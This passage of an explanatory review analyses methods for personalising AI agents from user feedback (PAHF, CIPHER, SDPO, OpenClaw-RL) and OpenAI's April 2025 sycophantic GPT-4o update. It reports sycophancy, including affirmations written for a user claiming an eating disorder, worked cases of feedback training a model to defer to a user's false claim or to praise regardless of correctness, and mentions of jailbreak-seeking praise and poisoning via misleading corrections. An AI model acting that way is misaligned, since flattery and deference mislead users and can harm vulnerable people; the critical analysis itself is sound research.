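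The operator should also report results on permanent criteria separately from the average score. A draft with an invented number could meet 11 of 12 criteria and score 92 per cent. Failing every draft that breaks a permanent criterion would prevent this, but it would also make the judge's mistakes more serious.

Someone other than the user has to choose these criteria, and they will not fit every case. The student might draft an abstract before her final results are in the paper, and the judge would then fail a correct number. She needs a way to dispute that mark without removing the criterion from later sessions.

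## PAHF: a memory that asks first and is corrected afterwards

PARL is slow to pick up a change in a user's style, even though the user could describe the change in one sentence. Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026) built an agent that learns from such sentences, which they present in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*. They developed the method, called PAHF, at Meta with researchers from Princeton and Duke.

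PAHF keeps short notes on each user. If it can't tell what the user wants, it asks before acting and records the answer. It also records the user's correction if it gets something wrong. The model's weights stay fixed, as they do when TAHI adapts through memory and skill files.

### Avery's favourite drink

Avery, one of the paper's simulated users, asks a household robot for a favourite drink. The robot can see herbal tea, coffee, iced tea and rice cakes. The agent controlling it searches its notes on Avery, finds nothing relevant, and asks which of the three drinks is Avery's favourite. Avery answers "Herbal tea, please." The agent saves this as a note and picks up the tea. The next time Avery asks for a favourite drink, the agent finds the note and brings herbal tea without asking.

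The researchers then change Avery's script so that coffee is the favourite. Avery's request is the same as before and gives no sign of the change, so the agent follows its note and brings herbal tea again. Avery replies that the preference has changed and asks for coffee. The agent updates the note and brings coffee at Avery's next request.

Before saving a note, a language model checks whether the user's reply contains personal information, which filters out replies such as "Thank you." It condenses each remaining reply into a short note, and the system looks for the most similar note already in memory. If the two are similar enough, the model merges them and replaces the old text. If not, the system adds the new note and leaves the old one unchanged.

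Avery's old preference disappears only because the system merges the two notes. If it had classified them as too different to merge, it would have kept both, and a later search could return the wrong one. *StaleBench* (2026) tested this with facts that change, such as which team a cyclist rides for. When memory held both the old and the new version, a similarity search returned the old one 53 per cent of the time.

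Merging has its own risks. The agent's first note describes herbal tea as Avery's favourite morning drink, but Avery doesn't mention mornings in the published exchange. The detail may come from another task, but if the model made it up, the note could mislead the agent about what Avery wants to drink in the afternoon.

### What goes wrong with only one kind of feedback

Liang and colleagues also tested an agent that could ask questions but not learn from corrections. It learned that Avery liked herbal tea and kept bringing it after Avery's preference changed. The agent asked only when it was unsure, and it treated a preference it had already noted as settled, so after the users' preferences changed it seldom asked, even though it was regularly wrong.

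Another agent could learn from corrections but could not ask questions. On Avery's first request it guessed coffee, because many people like coffee, and Avery had to correct it. When Avery's preference later changed, the agent adapted as well as PAHF did. But it could learn a preference only by first getting it wrong, and each mistake affects the user. Getting the wrong drink is a small nuisance, but buying the wrong laptop or sending the wrong email can do more damage.

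### The theorem and its assumptions

Liang and colleagues support this argument with a theorem about regret, which is the number of extra mistakes an agent makes compared with an imaginary agent that always knows what the user currently wants. The imaginary agent never errs, so regret is the number of mistakes the agent makes.

Suppose a user brings T tasks and changes preferences at most K times. A fraction γ of the tasks are ambiguous, meaning that even the best guess from what the agent knows has a substantial chance of being wrong. On each ambiguous task the agent asks k questions, each with m possible answers. Then

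expected regret ≤ K + γT / mᵏ

The first term allows one mistake for each change of preference, after which the user's correction repairs the memory. The second covers wrong guesses the agent still makes on ambiguous tasks after asking. With 1,000 tasks, 200 of them ambiguous, three changes of preference and one four-way question on each ambiguous task, the limit is 3 + 50 = 53 mistakes. Asking five questions on each ambiguous task would lower the limit to about three, but the agent would then ask 1,000 questions instead of 200, which the theorem does not take into account.

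The paper also proves that each kind of feedback is necessary. If an agent never asks, its expected number of mistakes on ambiguous tasks grows in proportion to the number of those tasks. If it never uses corrections and the preference changes once at a random moment, it gets at least a quarter of all tasks wrong on average.

These results assume that users answer truthfully and that every answer cuts the remaining chance of error to at most 1/m of what it was. They also assume that one correction gives the agent enough information to act correctly until the next change. This last assumption is optimistic, because an agent that learns Avery now prefers coffee still doesn't know where Avery now wants the cups kept.

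Another weakness of the proof that corrections are necessary is its assumption that no task is ambiguous, so the agent never asks. If the agent knew that the preference would change at some random moment, it would become unsure of its notes, and many tasks would then be ambiguous by the paper's definition. The agent could ask again on every tenth task, which would take 100 questions in 1,000 tasks and reveal any change within ten tasks. Corrections are therefore necessary only if the agent trusts its notes indefinitely.

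### The experiment

Liang and colleagues tested the agents on two benchmarks. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o, an old model by 2026, both to run the agents and to simulate the users from scripts.

In the household benchmark, 40 users asked a robot to fetch things or put them away, and the agent chose among four actions. The right action often depended on the situation. For example, one user, Alex, normally liked black coffee but wanted herbal tea when drowsy. In the shopping benchmark, 20 users asked for products such as laptops and cameras. The agent could buy one of three products or nothing, and a product was acceptable only if the user accepted all its listed features. A fixed program checked each purchase and, if it was wrong, reported the unacceptable feature.

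Both benchmarks had four phases, with 30 tasks per user in each household phase and 45 in each shopping phase. In the first phase, the agents started with no notes and went through the tasks several times with feedback. The second tested them on new tasks without feedback. The researchers then changed the scripts, reversing the household preferences and randomly reshuffling the shopping preferences. In the third phase, the agents repeated the first phase's tasks, which now had different right answers. The fourth tested them again without feedback.

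| Agent | Household, before change | Household, after change | Shopping, before change | Shopping, after change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3 | 44.8 | 27.8 | 27.0 |
| Questions only | 54.1 | 35.7 | 34.4 | 56.0 |
| Corrections only | 67.9 | 68.3 | 38.9 | 66.9 |
| PAHF (both) | 70.5 | 68.8 | 41.3 | 70.3 |

The figures are percentages of test tasks the agent got right. In the household benchmark, the agent that could only ask did worse after the change than an agent with no memory, so out-of-date notes were worse than none. The same agent improved by 21.6 points in shopping, which the paper does not explain. Its notes may still have had gaps to ask about, or "buy nothing" may have been the right answer more often after the change, since an agent whose old notes match none of the products will choose it. Either way, the evidence that asking fails after a change comes mainly from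 the household tasks.

The household scores before and after the change are also hard to compare. The agent without memory gained 12.5 points although it could not learn, so the new preferences must have been easier to guess. For example, bringing a drowsy person an energy drink, as Alex's new script requires, is closer to common sense than bringing herbal tea. PAHF's score hardly changed, but its lead over the agent without memory shrank from 38.2 points to 24.0.

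PAHF beat the agent that learned only from corrections by 0.5 to 3.4 points. The household differences, 2.6 and 0.5 points, are small compared with the reported uncertainty of 1.2 to 1.7 points on each score. The paper's text overstates the gap after the change because it quotes the household scores from before the change as if they came from after it.

Asking spared the user some early mistakes but added little to what the agent eventually learned. During learning, PAHF succeeded more often than the corrections-only agent on its first attempts and made fewer mistakes in total. By the time of the tests, the corrections-only agent had been through the tasks several times and had nearly caught up.

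Whether asking first is worth the interruption depends on how bad a mistake would be. *Personalizing Large Language Model Agents with Small Policy Models* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reuses PAHF's benchmarks and penalises its agent 0.08 for a question and 0.15 for a correction. If these were the only penalties and a question always prevented the mistake, asking would be better whenever the agent's guess had more than a 53 per cent chance of being wrong. The system learns when to ask from each user's reactions, since one person may want to confirm a booking while another dislikes follow-up questions.

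### An earlier approach: inferring preferences from edits

Two years earlier, *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) presented an agent that learns without asking users anything. In its framework, PRELUDE, a user edits the agent's draft and the agent tries to infer the preference behind the edit. The paper's method, CIPHER, uses a language model to describe that preference in words and stores the description with a record of the document it came from. For a new document, CIPHER looks up the preferences inferred from the most similar earlier ones.

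Gao and colleagues tested CIPHER on summarizing documents and writing emails, with 200 rounds of each task and GPT-4 playing the user. They measured effort by the number of tokens the user inserted, deleted or replaced. The best versions of CIPHER reduced this effort by 31 per cent for summaries and 73 per cent for emails, compared with an agent that learned nothing.

The simulated user wanted different things for different documents, such as bullet points for Wikipedia pages and a playful story for news articles. Summaries from agents that inferred a single preference for everything needed 20 to 35 per cent more editing than those from the agent that learned nothing. A note that is right in one setting can therefore do harm in another, even if the user never changes their mind.

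CIPHER takes less effort from users than PAHF because they only have to fix the draft, but an edit is harder to interpret than a sentence such as "now I prefer coffee." CIPHER also adds each inferred preference to its history without removing earlier ones, so if a user changed their mind, the history would contain both the old and new preferences. Gao and colleagues did not test this, since their simulated user's preferences never changed. *Actionable Feedback* (2026), which studies clinicians' edits to medical documents, points out that the simulated edits were not based on how people edit, and warns against treating every edit as correct.

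### Users without a script

PAHF's simulated users give corrections that are unusually easy to learn from. One tells the agent, "I've completely flipped my preferences," and names the old favourite and the new one. A real person might just say "coffee today," and the agent would have to work out whether coffee is a new favourite or an exception.

People may also never mention that an old note no longer applies. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested 400 such cases. In one, a user who cycles to work breaks a leg and later asks for help planning the commute. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the existing models tested, answered 55.2 per cent of the questions correctly. When the new information concerned the same fact as the old, the model recognized the change 92 per cent of the time if asked directly, but only 30 per cent if the question took the old fact for granted. Chao and colleagues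 raised overall accuracy to 68 per cent with a prototype that reviews related notes whenever new information arrives and retires those that no longer hold. PAHF rewrites only the note most similar to the correction, so news of a broken leg might leave the note about cycling unchanged.

Vague criteria are a problem for both kinds of feedback. The doctoral student from the earlier examples may not know how she wants her abstracts to open until she has seen a few drafts, as the EvalGen participants found with their own criteria. If the agent asks her beforehand, she may answer without having thought about it, and the agent will then have a saved note that makes it less likely to ask again. If she reads a draft and says it "isn't quite right," her reply contains no preference to save, and PAHF's filter may discard it.

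Inconsistent users are harder still, because PAHF treats every correction as the user's new preference. Suppose the student wants a direct opening in nine abstracts out of ten and a general one in the tenth, at random. An agent that always wrote direct openings would be wrong 10 per cent of the time. An agent that updated its note after every correction would be wrong whenever her wish differed from the one before, which is 18 per cent of the time. Waiting for two corrections in a row before changing the note would reduce this to about 12 per cent, but the agent would then make two mistakes instead of one each time she really changed her mind. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that PAHF does not explicitly handle mistaken or inconsistent feedback, and suggest that future agents detect conflicts and ask the user about them.

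The agent's success would also be harder to judge with real users. The benchmarks compare each action with a right answer scripted in advance, but the student has no such script. If she accepts a draft without comment, she may be satisfied, or she may have noticed a fault and not thought it worth correcting.

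## Learning from the user's next message: SDPO and OpenClaw-RL

PAHF turns a user's correction into a note without changing the model's weights. Two systems published in March 2026, SDPO and OpenClaw-RL, use the same kind of message to change the weights. They need only the message that the user sends after reading an answer. This requires less work from the user than TAHI, which trains on a finished draft that the user has helped to correct.

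### How SDPO turns a reply into an update

A language model can often improve its answer after the user complains about it. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) use a method called Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO) to train a model to answer as if it had seen the complaint beforehand. Self-distillation, which TAHI's researchers also tried, here means training the model to match the probabilities it assigns to each token when the user's reply is in its context.

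In one of the paper's examples, a user asks whether water is wet and wants a YES or a NO. The model answers "YES, water is wet," and the user objects that she asked for YES or NO only. SDPO adds her objection to the original question, with a line that introduces it as a future message to take into account. The model does not write a new answer. It goes back over the old one and computes how probable each token is now. The learning signal for a token, called its advantage, is

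advantage = log p(token, given the reply) − log p(token, without the reply)

where both probabilities also depend on the question and on the earlier tokens of the answer. Suppose the comma after YES had a probability of 0.20 without the reply and has 0.05 with it. Its advantage is log 0.05 − log 0.20, or about −1.39, and training makes the comma less likely. A token that rises from 0.30 to 0.60 has an advantage of about +0.69 and becomes more likely.

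During each update, SDPO holds the advantages fixed and adjusts the weights in proportion to them. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, on average, this moves the model's ordinary probabilities toward the ones it has when the reply is in its context. The method needs one more pass over existing text, but no judge or second answer. It also picks out particular words. For example, when a user asked for a more formal version of a work email, "Hey", "Quick" and "Just" had strongly negative advantages.

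If the user's next message is about something else, the model should learn nothing from it. In another example, the user receives an email draft and then asks for 27 × 4, and the advantages are close to zero throughout. The evidence for this is a set of illustrative exchanges, though. A relevant reply also isn't always a complaint. A user might like an informal email to a colleague and then ask for a formal version to send to a manager. SDPO would still make the informal words less likely the next time the user writes to a colleague.

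### The claim about the user's hidden reward

Researchers often describe what a user wants as a reward function, which gives each answer a number for how much the user values it. Nobody can observe this function. Kleine Buening and colleagues argue that SDPO nevertheless optimizes it implicitly, under two assumptions. One is that users are more likely to send replies that are worth more to them, according to

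p(reply, given the answer) ∝ p(reply) × exp[ r(answer, reply) ]

where r is the value of that answer followed by that reply. If two replies are equally common in general, one that is worth a unit more is about 2.7 times as likely. The other assumption is that a model with the reply in view follows Bayes' rule, so that it raises the probability of an answer exactly as far as the reply is evidence for it. The advantage of a whole answer, averaged over the replies that the user might send, is then

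average advantage = r(answer) − log Z(answer)

Here r(answer) is the answer's average value to the user, and Z is a normalizing term that makes the probabilities of the possible replies add up to 1.

The paper calls these assumptions idealized and acknowledges that language models do not literally apply Bayes' rule. It does not discuss another weakness of the formula, which is that Z depends on the answer and so does not cancel out when two answers are compared. Suppose a user values one answer at 2 and another at 5, whatever she writes next. Log Z is then 2 for the first answer and 5 for the second, and both have an average advantage of zero. SDPO would not favor the better answer, even if both assumptions held, because it can learn only about preferences that affect what the user writes. The result therefore suggests why the method might work but does not guarantee that it serves the user.

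### Results on real conversations

For their main experiment, Kleine Buening and colleagues used WildChat, a collection of conversations that people shared in exchange for free access to OpenAI's models. Most of the data came from WildFeedback, a selection of about 3 per cent of WildChat in which users complained, corrected the model or asked for revisions. WildFeedback supplied 14,000 conversations with at least one follow-up message, and about 50,000 pairs of a model's answer and the user's reply. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 had written the answers, so the four small models in the experiment learned from users' reactions to other models' answers.

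| Model and data | AlpacaEval 2.0 | IFEval | Arena-Hard, hard prompts | Arena-Hard, creative writing | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, selected | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 8.0 → 7.9 | 58.1 → 58.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, selected | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 13.7 → 16.2 | 62.5 → 63.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, random | 49.3 → 50.7 | 83.9 → 84.5 | 14.0 → 13.4 | 13.7 → 14.0 | 62.5 → 62.4 |
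| Olmo3-7B-SFT, selected | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 1.4 → 1.4 | 23.7 → 24.0 |
| Olmo3-7B-DPO, selected | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 8.2 → 10.0 | 28.4 → 28.7 |

The figures are percentages before and after training. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard use a language model to compare answers, IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions, and MMLU-Pro tests knowledge. The "random" row comes from 14,000 WildChat conversations that the researchers did not select for feedback.

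Most scores rose, including all five for Qwen3-8B on the selected data. But Qwen3-4B fell from 9.0 to 7.8 on the hard prompts, which are largely mathematics and coding, and Qwen3-8B fell from 14.0 to 13.4 on them after training on random conversations. These drops are exceptions to the claim in the paper's abstract that training improved models "without regressing other capabilities". The hard-prompt test has 500 questions, so a drop of 1.2 points is about six questions. Many of the gains are just as small, and the table has no margins of error.

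Kleine Buening and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B to imitate the logged answers. Its AlpacaEval score fell from 37.9 to 18.9, so SDPO's gains did not come from copying GPT-4. A further control would pair each answer with a reply from a different conversation. If the scores still rose, the content of the replies could not be the main cause of the gains.

### Noise in follow-up messages

An earlier study, *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025), was less encouraging about what models can learn from such replies. Liu, Zhang and Choi labelled every follow-up message in about 110 conversations from WildChat and LMSYS, a collection from a website where people compare chatbots. More than half of the messages in the later parts of conversations contained feedback, nearly all of it negative. The feedback was hard to detect automatically. GPT-4o-mini found only 36 per cent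 of the messages that contained feedback, and 39 per cent of those it flagged contained none.

Praise was a poor guide to quality. Many of the LMSYS requests that led to praise were attempts to get a chatbot to break its safety rules, and users praised the chatbot to encourage it to go further. A system that reinforced whatever users praised would learn to comply with such requests.

Liu, Zhang and Choi then used GPT-4o-mini to replace LMSYS answers that had drawn complaints, writing one version that took account of the complaint and another from the original request alone. A reward model, which scores answers automatically, scored the version informed by the complaint higher only 48 per cent of the time, even when it was given the complaint, and 19 per cent of the time when it was given only the original request. Two older models trained on the informed answers did better than models trained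 on the fresh answers in three of four comparisons on a set of 80 short questions, but worse in all four on longer and more complex ones.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, put much of the blame on the automatic judges. In 1,000 real cases, Gemini 3 Flash fixed the problem 89 per cent of the time when it could read the user's feedback and 70 per cent when it could not. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 53 and 26 per cent. When only the answer written with feedback fixed the problem, a stronger Gemini model acting as judge preferred that answer in just 34 per cent of cases for Gemini 3 Flash and 54 per cent for Qwen.

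Feedback clearly contains information that a model would otherwise lack, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. An answer counted as "fixed" if it did what the feedback asked, which favours a model that has read the feedback. The model that judged whether answers were fixed also agreed only weakly with human annotators on real conversations, scoring 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. On errors that the researchers had planted, it scored 0.81.

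The same study used another model to classify real feedback as personal or general, and only 47.9 per cent was classified as feedback that should apply to everyone who asks the same question. Don-Yehiya and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and later adds that it should be vegan. SDPO's main experiment trained one model on replies from thousands of people, and SDPO's update rule treats personal and general feedback alike.

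### SDPO with simulated users

Personal feedback is more useful when each user has a separate model, and Kleine Buening and colleagues tested this with simulated users. In the first experiment, Qwen3-4B summarized texts for a user who wanted concise, casual and beginner-friendly writing. The larger Qwen3-8B played the user. It commented briefly on each summary and was instructed to address only those preferences.

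Qwen3-8B also judged the results, choosing between the trained model's answer and the original model's on 256 new prompts. SDPO processed the interactions in batches of 16. The trained model won more than 85 per cent of the comparisons after 50 interactions (only about three updates) and more than 95 per cent after 200 (about 12 updates).

In another run, the researchers reversed the user's preference after 250 interactions, for example from concise and casual to detailed and professional, and SDPO soon reversed the style it had learned. They also introduced three compatible preferences, 500 interactions apart: a dislike of emojis, a dislike of filler praise such as "Good question", and a wish for short answers in plain text. The model kept the earlier preferences while it learned the later ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 simulated and judged these users because the smaller Qwen models were too unreliable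 to do so.

An untrained model with the user's profile in its prompt did about as well as SDPO, though SDPO sometimes did better. For preferences this simple, one correct line in memory would therefore provide most of the benefit immediately. SDPO finds the preference without being told, but so would a memory system that read the same replies.

Using one model as both user and judge probably inflates the results. If Qwen3-8B interprets "casual" oddly, a model trained with SDPO on its comments learns that interpretation and then scores well on it. The judge was also told to ignore factual accuracy, so a summary could win by being short and friendly even if it misreported the text.

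### OpenClaw-RL: a score and a hint

SDPO gives the model the user's raw message and relies on the model to infer what it implies. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds a second model to interpret the message first. The system trains the model behind OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. The user's copy of OpenClaw sends its requests to a server, which runs the model, judges earlier answers and trains on them at the same time, so the user never has to wait for an update. The server can also train the model on the results of the agent's actions, such as an error message from a program.

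The interpreting model, an LLM judge, produces two signals. The first is a score for the agent's answer, based on what happened next. It is +1 if the user moves on or says thanks, −1 if the user asks for a correction or repeats the request, and 0 if the reaction is unclear. The second is a hint, written only if the reply contains a useful correction. If a user replies "you should have checked the file first", the hint might be "Read the file before answering." As in SDPO, the system then computes how the hint changes the probabilities of the tokens in the old answer.

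A score is available for almost every answer, but it pushes all of the answer's tokens in the same direction. Hints are rarer and show which tokens to change. OpenClaw-RL adds the two losses together with equal weight:

loss = loss from the score + loss from the hint

The score part comes from GRPO. A user sees only one answer to each request, so the system has no other attempts to compare it with and uses the score itself.

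A vague or irrelevant hint can destabilize training, because it may move the model's probabilities far from their ordinary values and make the update large and erratic. The judge therefore writes three candidate hints. For every position in the answer, the system lists the four most likely tokens without the hint and the four most likely with it, and it selects the hint for which these lists overlap most. Wang, Chen and colleagues tested this with a larger model, Qwen3-32B. It needed 12.5 sessions to learn its users' preferences with selected hints, 16.1 with randomly chosen hints and 15.8 with scores alone, so random hints were no better than none. The rule may also work poorly when the user wants a large change, because it favours hints that change the model's behaviour least.

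As a second safeguard, the system clips each difference in log-probability to between −1 and +1. The comma in the SDPO example (−1.39) and a token whose probability fell from 0.20 to 0.002 (−4.6) would both count as −1. In a separate test on mathematics problems, answers kept getting longer during training without clipping until half of them reached the length limit, compared with a fifth with clipping.

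### Ten sessions or fifteen

Wang, Chen and colleagues tested the assistant on three users simulated by Qwen3-32B, with tasks based on school mathematics problems. A student used OpenClaw to do homework and didn't want the result to look AI-written, which meant no bold text, numbered lists or boxed answers. A teaching assistant used it to grade the homework and wanted comments of at least 100 tokens. A teacher used it to write feedback and wanted warm phrases such as "well done!"

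Each session began with a fixed request that did not mention these preferences. The researchers counted how many sessions it took for the agent's first response to satisfy the user in three sessions in a row. They compared OpenClaw-RL with Mem0 and Cognee, two systems that store what they learn as text outside the model.

| Method | Student | Teaching assistant | Teacher | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
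| OpenClaw-RL, score and hint | 11.6 / 19.2 | 8.2 / 11.8 | 11.4 / 14.0 | 10.3 / 15.0 |
| Score only | 15.4 / 22.8 | 12.0 / 22.4 | 14.8 / 18.0 | 14.1 / 21.1 |
| Hint only | 30.8 / 34.6 | 34.0 / 36.0 | 24.4 / 17.6 | 29.7 / 29.4 |
| Mem0 | 13.6 / 13.4 | 15.8 / 16.0 | 14.2 / 15.8 | 14.5 / 15.1 |
| Cognee | 14.6 / 15.6 | 15.4 / 14.8 | 14.8 / 15.0 | 14.9 / 15.1 |

In each cell, the first number is for three users who shared one model, and the second is for training on one user at a time. All numbers are averages over five trials, and lower is better.

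The paper's headline figure of 10.3 sessions is for the shared model, where Mem0 needed 14.5. With one user at a time, OpenClaw-RL needed 15.0 sessions and Mem0 needed 15.1. For the student, OpenClaw-RL needed 19.2 sessions and Mem0 only 13.4. In this experiment, an agent that learned from one person alone therefore adapted no faster by changing its weights, although it avoided the extra text that a memory system adds to the context.

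Wang, Chen and colleagues suggest that sharing helps because the three users' goals are connected. A simpler explanation is that three people supply data faster than one. The system trains after every 16 samples, so a shared model should receive more updates by each user's tenth session. The users also brought different kinds of task, so one model could be plain with the student and warm with the teacher. If two students had asked for the same homework help and only one liked numbered lists, a shared model could not have satisfied both from the first message.

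The result also depends on how many of the most likely tokens the system considers at each position. With two instead of four, the shared model needed 20.2 sessions, more than either memory system.

### What simulated users leave out

The preferences in both studies mostly concern surface features. A short program could check for bold text or count 100 tokens, and TAHI's agents learned rules of this kind most easily. Neither SDPO nor OpenClaw-RL tests harder preferences, such as how to frame a research problem.

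OpenClaw-RL's personal test also did not measure whether the work was right. In one of the paper's examples, the teacher's agent first wrote only "Correct answer: 189 hours." After training, it praised the pupil's precision, called the work brilliant and added several emojis. The pupil's answer was correct, but an agent could meet the same criterion by praising a wrong one.

The student's preference raises a different problem, because OpenClaw-RL optimizes for the person who is typing, regardless of the effect on other people. The teaching assistant grades the homework that the student's agent produced. In the shared condition, the same model helps the student disguise the use of AI and helps the teaching assistant grade the result. However, it is unclear how the simulated student actually behaved. The prompt in the paper's appendix forbids the student to ask for help in hiding the use of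 AI and makes the student ask for step-by-step explanations, which contradicts the description in the main text.

The best evidence on how closely simulated users resemble people comes from customer service. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 simulators use the same agent for the same 165 tasks, such as changing a flight. The agent succeeded 63.6 per cent of the time with people and up to 77.8 per cent with simulators. The best simulator scored 76.0 out of 100 on an index of similarity to people that combines behaviour, task outcomes and ratings, while groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7.

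The simulators were more polite than real people and gave more information at once. Of GPT-4o's messages, 49 per cent were polite and 1 per cent were short, compared with 15 per cent and 29 per cent of people's. People were more likely to write something like "This is ridiculous." OpenClaw-RL could score an answer from such a message but could hardly extract a hint from it, so learning from real people would probably be slower than learning from simulators.

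Zhou and colleagues caution that their participants were also playing a role, came from a mostly English-speaking American population and worked on one kind of task. Their agent did not learn, whereas SDPO and OpenClaw-RL use the simulated user's messages for both training and testing, so a flaw in the simulator affects both.

Results also depend on which model simulates the user. When *Lost in Simulation* (2026) changed only the simulator, from one version of Claude Sonnet to another, an agent's success rate changed by nearly nine points. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) points out that a simulated user cannot abandon the goal it has been given. OpenClaw-RL's simulated users likewise keep asking for revisions until they are satisfied. A real student might copy out a bad answer or close the program without replying, and then neither SDPO nor OpenClaw-RL would have a message to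 learn from. Making simulators more lifelike may not be enough, because a simulator can score well on existing measures of realism without giving feedback useful for evaluating agents, according to *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026).

### When the user is wrong

The simulated users in these studies defined what counted as a good answer, so they could not be wrong about it. Real users also make factual mistakes, and neither paper tests what happens when they do. The following example is therefore an inference from the update rules.

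Suppose a user writes that 2100 will be a leap year and asks the agent to confirm it. The agent correctly answers "No", because a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. The user insists that the agent is wrong, since 2100 is divisible by 4. Seeing that objection may make the model less sure of its answer. If the probability of "No" falls from 0.90 to 0.30, SDPO gives "No" an advantage of about −1.10, and the update makes the model less likely to say "No" the next time someone makes the same claim. After many such exchanges on different subjects, the model could become less likely to contradict users in general, even before they object.

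The damage depends on how much an objection shifts the model's answer. If the probability of "No" fell only to 0.88, the advantage would be about −0.02 and the model would learn almost nothing from the objection. SDPO would therefore do most harm to a model that already tends to defer when users object, because it would train the model to defer in its first answer, before any objection.

OpenClaw-RL adds to the problem because its instructions tell the judge to treat any request for a change as negative feedback, but not to check whether the user is right. A judge that followed them would give the correct answer a score of −1 and might also write a hint to treat 2100 as a leap year. Clipping would limit the size of the hint's effect on each token but would not change its direction.

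Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that users' replies may reward evasive, misleading or rule-breaking answers, and that someone could use continual personalization to steer a model towards unsafe or manipulative behaviour. SDPO cannot by itself distinguish harmless replies from hostile ones. Wang, Chen and colleagues warn that misleading corrections could poison a model, and call for stronger filtering of the training data. They add that a model trained on one person's conversations may hold private information, which would make it a target for attackers.

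Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest a possible guard, in which the prompt that introduces the user's reply could include principles for interpreting feedback. One principle might be to accept corrections of style but check corrections of fact. If the model followed it in the leap-year case, the probability of "No" would stay near 0.90 despite the user's objection. The researchers did not test this guard. It would work only if the model could recognize the user's mistake and keep its answer under pressure, and the models in their experiments were small, with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

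## Learning from all users at once: the GPT-4o update and Cursor's coding model

In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that agreed with its users too readily. The company had just added users' ratings to the model's training. Cursor also trains its coding model on users' reactions, mostly what they do with the code it writes. Both companies use reactions from many people to update a single shared model.

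### Five days in April

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. It expected the change to be subtle and did not announce it in advance. By Sunday, staff could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, they edited the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives in every conversation) to limit the problem quickly. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

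The updated model flattered people, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, repeats a Bloomberg example in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations about going hungry, which ChatGPT wrote. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the episode, published on April 29.

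### How ratings entered the training

OpenAI first trains a chat model on examples of good answers, then uses reinforcement learning with several reward signals. These measure, for example, whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI considers this signal generally useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But a thumbs-up may mean only that the answer was pleasant to read.

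The update also changed how the model used memory and gave it newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A small example shows how changes that look harmless separately could do this. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while signals that favour agreement score them 0.4 and 0.9. If the signals that favour agreement have a combined weight of w and the main signal has the rest, the totals are

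honest answer: 0.8 − 0.4w

flattering answer: 0.6 + 0.3w

At a weight of 0.1, the honest answer scores 0.76 and the flattering answer 0.63. At 0.3, the flattering answer scores slightly higher, 0.69 to 0.68. Three changes that each shifted 0.1 of the weight would pass if tested one at a time, but together they would make training favour the flattering answer. These numbers are invented, since OpenAI has not published its weights.

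### Why the tests looked good

OpenAI ran four kinds of checks before a release. Offline evaluations tested the model on fixed sets of prompts in areas such as mathematics, coding and chat. Safety evaluations could block a release, but they dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. Experts talked to the model. In an A/B test, a small number of users received the new model, and OpenAI compared their ratings, preferences between answers and usage patterns with those of other users.

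None of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were working on related problems, such as models that mirror their users or encourage emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

The A/B test had a different weakness. One of its measures was the thumbs rating, which the training had just rewarded. If training had made the answers more pleasing but no better, this rating would still have improved. OpenAI does not make this point, and says only that its A/B tests lacked the signals to show sycophancy in enough detail.

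Ratings also come too early to capture some harms. A user whom ChatGPT encourages to quit a job may give the answer a thumbs-up that evening and regret quitting a month later. OpenAI wrote in April that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

The expert testers came closest to catching the problem. Some felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI weighed these impressions against good test results and released the update because the users who had tried it liked it, a decision it later called "the wrong call."

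### What OpenAI established and what it suspected

OpenAI knows what it put into the update, which checks it ran and what its testers told it. The behaviour became noticeably worse with the update, so the cause almost certainly lay somewhere in it, but OpenAI is much less sure which part was responsible. In its May account, OpenAI gives an "early assessment" that each change may have contributed, and says that user feedback likely amplified the shift. It has seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but has no evidence that memory does so broadly. Other researchers have studied this question in experiments.

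The April account is more definite, attributing the model's disingenuous support for users to too much attention to short-term feedback. It also describes OpenAI as already using thumbs ratings in training, whereas the May account describes an additional reward based on them. Both can be true if OpenAI had previously used the ratings in some other way, but neither account explains what changed.

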